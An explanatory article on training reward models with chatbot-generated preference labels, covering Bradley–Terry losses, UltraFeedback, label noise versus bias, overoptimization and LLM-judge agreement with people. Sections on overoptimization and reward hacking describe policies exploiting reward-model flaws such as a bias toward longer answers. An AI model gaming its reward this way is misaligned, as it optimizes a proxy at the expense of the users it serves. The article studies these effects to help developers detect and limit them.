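# Training reward models on chatbot-generated preference data: how well the labels track human judgement and what can go wrong

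## How a chatbot's judgements become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers use this number to train a chatbot to give answers that score higher. The first reward models for chatbots were trained on comparisons by paid raters, who read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2022, and widely since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers have given much of the raters' work to a strong chatbot. The chatbot picks the better of two answers, and developers train the reward model on its choices. This variant is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

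The policy is the language model in training. The labeller model is the strong chatbot that compares answers, and a synthetic label is its record of which answer it judged better. Synthetic labels cost far less than human ones, but a reward model trained on them learns to predict the chatbot's choices, so its usefulness depends on how closely those choices match people's.

### From comparisons to a score

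Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats this as the core problem of the field and describes preference data as the proxy that developers use instead. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a preference label marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected.

To turn these records into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer i to answer j is

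P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Strengths that must stay positive are awkward to compute with, so developers write p = exp(r), where the score r can be any number at all. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) then gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

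The reward model itself usually starts life as an ordinary language model. As Lambert describes the standard design, developers attach a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The model scores both answers in a record, and training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the label in the data, and it is calculated the same way whether a person or a program supplied that label. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and the model changes little, whereas if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the adjustment is large. A wrong label therefore causes the largest adjustments on pairs that the model had ranked correctly. Most developers go through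 the data only once, because further passes lead the model to memorise it.

Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. The simpler is best-of-n: the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. No further training takes place. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, give the usual objective, which is to make the average of the following as large as possible:

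r(prompt, answer) − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and λ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference labels without a separate reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Its loss still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so errors in the labels still reach the policy.

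### Four jobs that a chatbot can take over

The term "AI feedback" is imprecise because making preference data involves four kinds of work, and a chatbot can do any of them while people do the rest.

| Work | What people contributed | What a chatbot does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | The questions users really bring, in their own words | Generates new prompts from examples, or rewrites old ones |
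| Playing the user | Follow-up questions, corrections, changes of mind | Produces the human side of a conversation, as a simulated user |
| Writing answers | Text by hired writers | Supplies several answers of varying quality |
| Rating answers | A judgement of which answer is better | Scores each answer, or picks one of two |

Only the last of these yields a synthetic label. A dataset can combine real users' questions with machine ratings, or machine-written conversations with human ratings. The first kind lacks human judgement in its ratings, while in the second, people may be judging answers to questions that nobody would have asked. Lambert reports that models have largely replaced people in writing answers, because few human writers can match them at scale, but he finds the picture more mixed for preference labels.

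Some methods label answers by how they were produced, without comparing them. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) review several in *RMBOOST*. One assumes that a strong model's answer is better than a weak model's. Another gives the same model two contrasting instructions, one for a good answer and one for a bad one. In Shen and colleagues' own method, a language model writes a first answer, the program chooses a label ("more preferred" or "less preferred"), and the model then writes a second answer to fit that label, improving or worsening the first on points such as accuracy or coverage. They argue that labels made this way contain fewer mistakes. A drawback is that the second answer no longer resembles what a model would write without such instructions.

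### One prompt through UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback, a dataset released in 2023, made synthetic labels common among developers of open models. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes its construction in enough detail to follow a single prompt through it. The example used here is an invented prompt, "Explain to a ten-year-old why we always see the same side of the Moon."

**Collecting instructions.** The team gathered 63,967 instructions, only some of them written by people, from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Another 20,000 came in equal parts from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, which language models had largely written. The rest were a wide range of academic language tasks and questions designed to test truthfulness.

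To collect answers to each instruction, a program drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It also gave each model a randomly drawn principle to follow, such as being truthful or admitting uncertainty. The pool deliberately included models of several sizes from the same family, because if every answer in one family's style were good, a reward model could learn to recognise the style and ignore the quality.

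Suppose the Moon question goes to LLaMA2-70B-Chat, GPT-4, Falcon-40B-Instruct and Alpaca-7B. LLaMA2 explains that the Moon turns once in the time it takes to circle the Earth, and suggests walking round a chair while facing it. GPT-4 gives the same explanation in terms of tidal locking and angular momentum, which is correct but would not help a child. Falcon gives one vague sentence, and Alpaca wrongly says that the Moon does not spin.

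**Rating.** GPT-4 was the labeller model. It scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. A written scale fixed what the numbers meant; on instruction-following, 1 stood for an irrelevant answer and 5 for one that met every requirement. All four answers to an instruction went into the same request, so that GPT-4 would hold them to one standard. In total it rated 255,864 answers, which makes just over a million scores. For the Moon question they might look like this:

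| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

GPT-4 can score its own answer below those of weaker models. In a real example from Cui and colleagues, about the best time of day to take vitamin D, GPT-4 gave its own answer 4 for instruction-following and answers from two weaker models 5, giving its own answer's lack of detail as the reason.

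GPT-4 also critiqued each answer on its own and gave it one overall mark out of ten. A reward model trained on these overall marks was slightly less accurate than the one trained on marks for four separate aspects, and the drop was clearest on one set of human comparisons not used in training. Cui and colleagues suspect that marking the aspects separately and seeing the answers side by side both helped.

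In each pair, the answer with the higher average score counts as chosen. Four answers can form six pairs, and the Moon question yields all six, including LLaMA2 over GPT-4 and Falcon over Alpaca. The full dataset has 340,025 pairs, or about 5.3 per instruction rather than six, presumably because tied answers don't form a pair.

"Trained on UltraFeedback" can refer to quite different sets of labels, because other teams have turned the same scores into pairs differently. A common version keeps one pair per prompt, matching the best answer with one of the other three at random. Shen and colleagues paired only the best answer with the worst, and kept the pair only if the scores were at least 1.5 points apart. The Moon question would be kept, with LLaMA2's answer paired against Alpaca's, because their scores differ by 2.5 points.

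**Training the reward model.** Cui and colleagues added a margin m to the usual loss:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The margin m is the gap between the two average scores divided by 4, the largest gap possible, so it never exceeds 1. LLaMA2 and Falcon are 1.5 points apart, which gives m = 0.375. If the reward model puts LLaMA2's answer ahead by 0.5, the loss is 0.63 with the margin, compared with 0.47 without it. The margin thus trains the reward model to separate two answers more widely when their average scores are further apart.

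The team trained its main reward model on both chatbot and human judgements. Of the 749,702 training pairs, 55% came from three older datasets in which people had made the choices.

For best-of-n sampling, the team drew up to 16 answers from their own chatbot, UltraLM-13B, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that counts wins against an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 76.5% with one answer to 84.6% with two and 91.5% with sixteen. For a question about what the @ sign does in Python, the reward model gave −0.73 to a wrong answer, −0.10 to a longer, partly correct one, and 0.42 to a correct one with a working example.

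The team also ran PPO for 80 rounds of 512 answers each. In each round, the policy wrote new answers to prompts like the Moon question, the reward model scored them, and the update made high-scoring answers more probable. UltraLM's average win rate over three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the benchmarks, so some of the gain may be a better fit to GPT-4's preferences. When Cui and colleagues had students make the same kind of comparison, GPT-4's choices matched an individual student's about 60% of the time.

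### Hard labels, soft labels and distillation

A hard label records only which answer won, while a soft label also records the labeller model's uncertainty. A language model that must reply "A" or "B" assigns a probability to each before it replies, and a developer can use those probabilities as the soft label. For the two best Moon answers, they might be 0.6 for LLaMA2's and 0.4 for GPT-4's.

The loss for a soft label weights both outcomes. With Δ for the lead of A's score over B's,

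L = −[0.6 · log σ(Δ) + 0.4 · log σ(−Δ)]

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.6, at a lead of about 0.41. If the reward model increases the lead to 2, the loss rises from 0.67 to 0.93. With a hard label for A, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the lead grows. Hard labels also make no distinction between a 0.51 preference and a 0.99 preference. UltraFeedback's margins recover some of that lost information in a different way.

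Training on soft labels is a standard case of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. Here the labeller model is the teacher, the reward model is the student, and the probabilities express preferences. The loss above is a cross-entropy, which is the sum of the teacher's own uncertainty and the divergence between teacher and student (Lambert gives the algebra for the general case). The student cannot affect the teacher's uncertainty, so it can reduce the loss only by moving closer to the teacher. Hard labels carry less information per comparison, but developers also call training on them distillation, in the looser sense of training one model on a stronger model's output.

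Even a perfectly trained reward model would reproduce the labeller model's choices, including those where people would have chosen differently.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. The same paper introduced the term RLAIF. In the method's preference step, as Lambert recounts it, a language model receives a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B), and one or more principles from a written list called the constitution. It then picks the answer that better fits the principles, which may concern, for example, whether an answer encourages violence. With early models, developers ended the request with "The answer is:" and checked whether "A" or "B" had the higher probability. Now the model more often reasons in writing before it chooses. The rest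 of RLHF is unchanged. People wrote the principles once and no longer judged each pair of answers.

In March 2023, Ji, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content*, had ChatGPT rank answers from five models to 3,000 Chinese prompts. They compared its rankings with those of 129 colleagues at their company, three of whom ranked the answers to each prompt, and found the two consistent "to a certain extent". They therefore proposed using ChatGPT's rankings as an initial set of preference labels for training a reward model, or using ChatGPT directly as the reward model. They warned that with the second approach, a model that constantly fits itself to ChatGPT's preferences may never surpass ChatGPT.

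Later the same year, Dubois and colleagues released AlpacaFarm, a framework that uses language models to simulate human annotators. Researchers can use it to try out training methods without paying for new human labels each time.

### What the labels cost

The main reason to use a chatbot's labels instead of people's is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. At those rates, 340,000 comparisons, the size of UltraFeedback, would cost under $3,400 from a model and at least $340,000 from people, which is more than most university groups can afford. Human labour also costs about the same from year to year, while models get better at the task and cheaper for a given quality.

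Speed matters too, although it is harder to quantify. A team that changes its criteria for a good answer can rewrite the labeller model's instructions and run it again. With human raters, the team would have to write new guidelines and pay for another round of labelling.

### Published recipes in 2026

Some recent recipes also drop the labeller model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family from the research institute Ai2, describes this approach for the preference data used to train its reasoning version. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer is always marked as the preferred one. The principle, called delta learning, is that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either one.

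The Olmo team's main evidence is a comparison on one 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks before this stage. Further training to imitate the larger Qwen's answers lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on the pairs, with those same answers as the preferred ones, raised it to 72.9, although the score for following precise instructions fell. For its non-reasoning version, the team added pairs judged by a GPT model. Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 also relied on pairs of answers from a large and a small model, according to Melikidze and colleagues. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on Olmo 3's published pairs.

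The shortcut may not suit reward models. Melikidze and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model on pairs from the two Qwen models, and did the same with pairs picked at random from 30 models and judged by a labeller model. The Qwen pairs were far better for DPO, raising the average benchmark score by 0.137 against 0.046. The random pairs were better for the reward model, raising its score on the RewardBench 2 test by 0.278 against 0.100. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the Qwen pairs' weaker result there to a lack of variety, since every pair compares the same two models. A reward model might well learn to tell the two apart by their style and learn little about quality. The choice of models matters for DPO too. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports consistently low performance when other pairs of models wrote the answers.

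For its Nemotron models, Nvidia combines human preference data from the labelling firm Scale AI with feedback from language models, according to Lambert.

With rubric-based rewards, which spread from late 2024, a language model first writes a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. During reinforcement learning, another model checks each new answer against the list to produce the reward. One template for science questions that Lambert reprints specifies 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A shortened rubric for the Moon question could give 5 points for stating that the Moon turns once per orbit, 3 for words a ten-year-old knows and 1 for something to try at home, and take off 2 for claiming that the Moon does not spin. If the points are added up, LLaMA2's answer earns 9, GPT-4's earns 5 and Alpaca's earns 1. This method uses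 no pairs of answers and no Bradley–Terry formula. Chatbots decide both which criteria count and whether an answer meets them. Lambert regards the method as established for skills such as scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, where a good answer has recognisable parts but no program can check it outright.

The largest companies disclose less, but Lambert writes that they still treat human preference data as a substantial competitive advantage, even though academic studies often find that synthetic labels do about as well. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. His rule of thumb is that human labels are high-noise and low-bias, and synthetic labels are the reverse. People disagree with one another and make mistakes, but their mistakes vary. A labeller model is more consistent, so it tends to repeat the same mistakes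 throughout the data.

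## What theory predicts when labels are wrong at random and when they are wrong in one direction

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. This can be stated exactly using the Bradley–Terry model. Averaging over many labels cancels out noise but not bias, which favours the same kind of answer every time. Lambert adds that human data gives a very reliable signal once filtered, whereas synthetic data can have unintended effects on the finished model. The algebra supports most of this, with some exceptions that matter in practice.

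### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose that answer A is truly better than answer B by a reward gap d. A careful rater prefers A with probability σ(d), which already allows for some disagreement: at d = 1, even a careful rater picks B 27% of the time. Now suppose that raters also record the opposite of their judgement in a fraction e of cases, through haste or misreading. A label favours A if the judgement favoured A and the rater recorded it correctly, or if the judgement favoured B and the rater flipped it:

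P(label for A) = (1 − e)·σ(d) + e·(1 − σ(d)) = e + (1 − 2e)·σ(d)

With d = 1 and e = 0.2, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.639. A reward model fitted to many such labels learns the gap that corresponds to 0.639, which is log(0.639/0.361), or about 0.57. This is more than 40% smaller than the original gap, but A still gets the higher reward. The ranking stays the same whenever e is below 0.5, since 1 − 2e is then positive.

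More data helps offset the noise. A single label points to the better answer 64% of the time, a majority of 25 labels does so about 93% of the time, and a majority of 101 labels more than 99%. Developers rarely buy 101 labels for one pair, but a reward model combines what it learns from similar pairs, which has much the same effect. At these values, developers need about three times as many labels as they would without the noise to establish which answer is better with the same confidence.

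An error rate of 0.2 is realistic for human labellers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If two labellers err independently at the same rate e, on pairs that have a right answer, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Under those assumptions, the two figures correspond to error rates of about 0.25 and 0.16.

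Wang and colleagues also looked for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. They trained ten reward models on it and averaged the models' scores for each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the answer that the rater had rejected. In one of these pairs, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. All ten models had trained on that label, but the rest of the data outweighed it, as the algebra predicts. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest averages were less accurate on held-out comparisons.

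### A consistent bias changes the order

Suppose the labeller scores answers by r + b·z, where r is true quality, z is another feature, such as length, and b is the weight the labeller wrongly gives z. If b = 0.5 and the better answer leads by 0.4 in quality but is one unit shorter, the gap in the labeller's scores is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the labeller prefers the better answer with probability σ(−0.1) = 0.475.

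A single label is still right almost half the time. The majority of 101 labels is right only about 31% of the time, and the majority of 10,001 is almost never right. Adding labels therefore makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order. If the labeller model returns the same verdict every time, every label is wrong.

Two labellers can have the same agreement rate but make different kinds of error. Suppose quality (r) and length (z) vary independently across answers, each following a standard normal distribution, and one labeller always picks the answer with the higher r + 0.5z. It picks the better answer in 85% of random pairs. An unbiased labeller that flips 15% of its labels at random also picks the better answer in 85% of pairs, but its mistakes cancel out over a large dataset. The first labeller's mistakes all favour the longer answer, in pairs where the difference in quality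 is small, and a reward model trained on its labels learns to give length half as much weight as quality.

Such features are easy to find in practice. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to isolate them.

### Where the rule of thumb is too simple

Human raters share biases too. If most raters are impressed by confident prose, hiring more of them will not remove the effect. Human disagreement is also not always error. When one rater likes brevity and another likes detail, averaging their labels produces a compromise that may suit neither.

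Random errors can also act like bias when they are more common for some kinds of pairs than others. Suppose users value good formatting and factual accuracy equally, with a gap of 1 for each. Raters mislabel 5% of the pairs that differ in formatting, but 35% of the pairs that differ by a subtle factual error. By the formula for random flips, the fitted gaps are 0.89 for formatting and 0.28 for accuracy. The reward model therefore gives formatting about three times the weight of accuracy, even though the raters have no preference for formatting over accuracy.

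Chatbot labels can also be noisy. Lambert himself cites work showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators. They are also known to prefer whichever answer comes first, but this bias turns into noise if the developer shuffles the order. Suppose coming first is worth 1 point and the better answer leads by 1. The labeller prefers the better answer with probability σ(2) = 0.88 when it comes first and σ(0) = 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.69, compared with σ(1) = 0.73 without the bias, so the better answer still ranks higher but by a smaller margin. The same bias would do real damage in a dataset that always listed the larger model's answer first, because it would consistently favour that model.

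### What optimization does with an irrelevant feature

A biased reward model does its harm through the answers it selects. Keep r and z as independent standard normal variables and set b = 0.5, so that the reward model scores each answer as s = r + 0.5z. The variance of s is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and its standard deviation is 1.118. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, so the best of 16 answers has an average score of 1.766 × 1.118 = 1.97. Quality and the irrelevant feature each rise with the score, in proportion to their covariance with it:

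average r of the winner = 1.97 × (1 / 1.25) = 1.58

average z of the winner = 1.97 × (0.5 / 1.25) = 0.79

A perfect reward model would have raised quality by 1.77, so the bias removes about a tenth of the possible gain. It also makes the typical answer 0.79 standard deviations longer, and this extra length is unrelated to quality.

Whether this is harmless depends on z. If users are indifferent to the feature, the developer loses only a little efficiency. If long answers waste their time, the harm may grow faster than the benefit. Suppose users lose z² points as length departs from the ideal in either direction. The gain in quality then grows in proportion to the winning score, while the loss grows roughly with its square. The overall value peaks when n is between about 50 and 60 and then declines, even though the reward model's score keeps rising.

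A labeller bias that was tolerable for a weak policy can dominate training once the policy improves. Suppose the policy's answers have become so uniformly good that quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, while length varies as much as before. Best-of-16 then raises quality by 0.27 and length by 1.51. The labeller's bias hasn't changed, but the answers now differ so little in quality that length has more influence on which one is chosen.

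### The gold-model experiments

The standard measurement of overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human raters would have required an enormous number of labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

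The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by D, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point, and fitted two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = D·(α − β·D)

reinforcement learning: gold score = D·(α − β·log D)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at D = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller β, and more data raised the gold score, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their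 settings.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two effects. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, selecting for a high score raises both in proportion to their variances, as in the best-of-16 example, where 80% of the winning score was quality. When the noise is normally distributed, the gold score can be lower than the reward model's score predicts, but it can never decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then keep rewarding length in answers that are already far too long. They had seen this failure in other experiments.

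These were, in effect, experiments with synthetic labels, and the labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require bad labels. A reward model trained on a chatbot's choices has a second source of error, which is the difference between the chatbot's judgement and that of the people it stands in for. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the mismatch between labels and real human intent. If a chatbot had supplied the gold scores, the curves would show when further optimization stopped improving the policy in the chatbot's judgement, but users might have stopped seeing improvement earlier.

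*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found overoptimization in DPO and related methods too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tests in which reward models that reason in writing before giving a score did better on validation tasks than those that give only a score. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once a policy was trained against the models.

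Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning resembles the best-of-n calculation, in which the maximum of n normal draws grows like the square root of log n. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, so it can support only a limited amount of selection. A developer should let the limit K grow in proportion to log M. A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a looser one risks overoptimization.

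They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square root fitted the larger reward models better. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square-root term only from 2.83 to 3.55, so the returns to buying more labels diminish steeply.

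Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking. The same rule held, though it fit slightly less closely. This is good evidence that random error slows learning without misdirecting it. Their theorem for noisy labels assumes that the errors are independent once the true rewards are fixed, and a shared preference for longer answers would violate that assumption. With a biased labeller, the rule would describe progress towards r + b·z.

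### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier model wrote, but the policy's writing changes during training. Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true value of 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words. If the training answers cluster evenly around 100 words, a linear reward model learns to add 2 points for each extra hundred words, which is roughly correct for those answers. When the policy moves from 100-word to 400-word answers, the reward model's score rises by 6 points while the true value falls by 3.

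More labels on the original answers would only give a more precise estimate of the slope of 2. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves the general result that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the first policy's answers usually differs from the best fit to a later policy's answers. Even unlimited data from the first policy does not remove this difference.

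The direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β·D·log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the extra rounds don't reduce the shortfall contained in α.

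Synthetic labels help here because a labeller model can judge new answers every round at little cost. A developer who reuses a published dataset loses this advantage. UltraFeedback's answers came from 2023 models, some as weak as Alpaca-7B, so a reward model trained on them may be out of date for a 2026 policy before the policy's training starts. Fresh labels still carry the labeller's bias into each round, and training a model repeatedly on its own output creates further problems.

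Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for staleness without new labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likelier to write. The weight of a pair is

w = [π_now(chosen) · π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) · π_start(rejected)]

where each π is the probability that a policy writes that answer. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time according to a gold reward model, and the corrected method with three rounds 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and also judged the results, the figures were 57.0% and 70.4%.

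The weights probably account for only part of the improvement. The team raised them to the power 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating, and this makes the weights nearly equal. The method also measures drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised PPO from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

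If bias is the main fault of synthetic labels, the natural repair is to buy a small number of human labels, measure the bias and subtract it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on this repair for evaluation, where the aim is to estimate how often a finished model's answers succeed. The estimate combines n human verdicts with a much larger number of verdicts from a judge:

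estimate = (judge's average on the large set) + (average of human minus judge on the n shared items)

The second term removes the bias. However many verdicts the judge supplies, the precision of that term depends on n. With the best possible weighting of the judge's verdicts, the judge makes the human labels worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better under the same conditions. Their main theorem then says that if the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 0.5 but no higher than the evaluated model's own success rate, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at best double the value of the human labels.

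The actual saving can be much smaller. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge recognises 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, then ρ² is 0.26 and 1,000 human labels are worth at most 1,360. A judge can even agree with the truth most of the time and save nothing. If a judge ignored the answers and passed 90% of them at random, it would agree with the truth 82% of the time on a model that is right 90% of the time. Its average would be correct, but ρ would be zero.

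The theorem applies to unbiased estimates from yes-or-no verdicts on randomly drawn items. Its condition on the judge is meant for cases where a new model may be better than the judge and judging is about as hard as answering. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model raises the ceiling on savings from a factor of two to a factor of four. Choosing items more cleverly than at random might also help, although it rarely did in the paper's tests.

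When chatbots are compared with each other, a model's score is its win rate, which is often near 50%. A decent judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem's condition fails, but the formula with ρ still applies. If the two models are evenly matched and the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, 80% agreement gives a factor of 1.56, and a factor of 2 requires about 85% agreement. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, Dorner and colleagues found factors below 2 for all six models. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

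The bound does not apply directly to training. Dorner and colleagues allow the judge's bias to be different for every model it evaluates, so each new model needs its own human labels. A training set may instead have a single bias shared by every pair. If a labeller model's only fault is to overvalue length by 0.5 per unit, a modest sample of human labels is enough to estimate that number and correct hundreds of thousands of labels. Training can also tolerate errors that don't change the order of answers, whereas an evaluation has to get the number itself right. Training still needs human labels, because a labeller's bias cannot be measured from its own verdicts, however many there are. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply equally to poorly instructed crowd workers measured against experts.

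Mixing human labels into the training set corrects the bias only weakly. In the earlier pair, where the better answer led by 0.4, the biased labeller chose it with probability 0.475, and an unbiased rater would choose it with probability 0.599. If people supply a fifth of the labels, the average probability of choosing the better answer is almost exactly 0.5, and the reward model learns to score the two answers as equally good.

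Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the subtraction to DPO. They compute the loss on the chatbot's labels, use pairs with both kinds of label to estimate how much the loss changes when the chatbot's choice replaces the person's, and subtract that change. In their bound on the resulting policy's shortfall, the term for human labels is proportional to (ν/n)^(1/4), where ν is the rate at which the chatbot and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. If disagreement fell from 40% to 10%, a quarter of the human labels would be enough to keep that term the same. The saving in this bound is not capped at a factor of two, but an upper bound on error cannot show how few labels would be enough. The bound also has a term for differences between the answers people judged and those the chatbot judged, which can be hard to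 estimate.

Their experiments used evaluators with deliberately added biases, which agreed with the target labels 63% to 67% of the time. With target labels on 20% of the data, the corrected methods beat simply mixing the two kinds of label and came close to training on target labels for all the data. However, a sentiment model supplied the target labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summaries and dialogue, so none came directly from people.

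## How often synthetic labels match human choices

The simplest check on a labeller model is to show it and a person the same pairs of answers and count how often they choose the same one. Published agreement rates range from barely above 50% to 88%, partly because the chatbots differed and partly because researchers counted agreement differently and chose pairs of very different difficulty. Most of the researchers were testing chatbots as judges of finished models, but judges and labeller models both do the same job of picking the better answer.

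### The 2023 studies

In their Chinese-language study, Ji and colleagues had ChatGPT rank five models' answers either by marking each one separately from 1 to 5 or by ranking all five at once. They compared both sets of rankings with the average of three people's rankings, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Separate marking gave a correlation of 0.53 overall, but 0.80 for writing tasks, 0.63 for brainstorming, 0.35 for mathematics and 0.30 for standard language tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. ChatGPT and the people put the same answer first for 68% of prompts with separate marking and 35% with joint ranking, where guessing would give 20%. Joint ranking did worse partly because the team had to cut long answers to fit ChatGPT's input limit. Ji and colleagues do not report how often the three people agreed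 with one another, so these figures cannot be compared with a human baseline.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often GPT-4 and people preferred the same chatbot answers. Six chatbots, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the team counted a tie if its verdicts conflicted. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. When the team left out every comparison in which either judge had called a tie, the rates rose to 85% and 81%.

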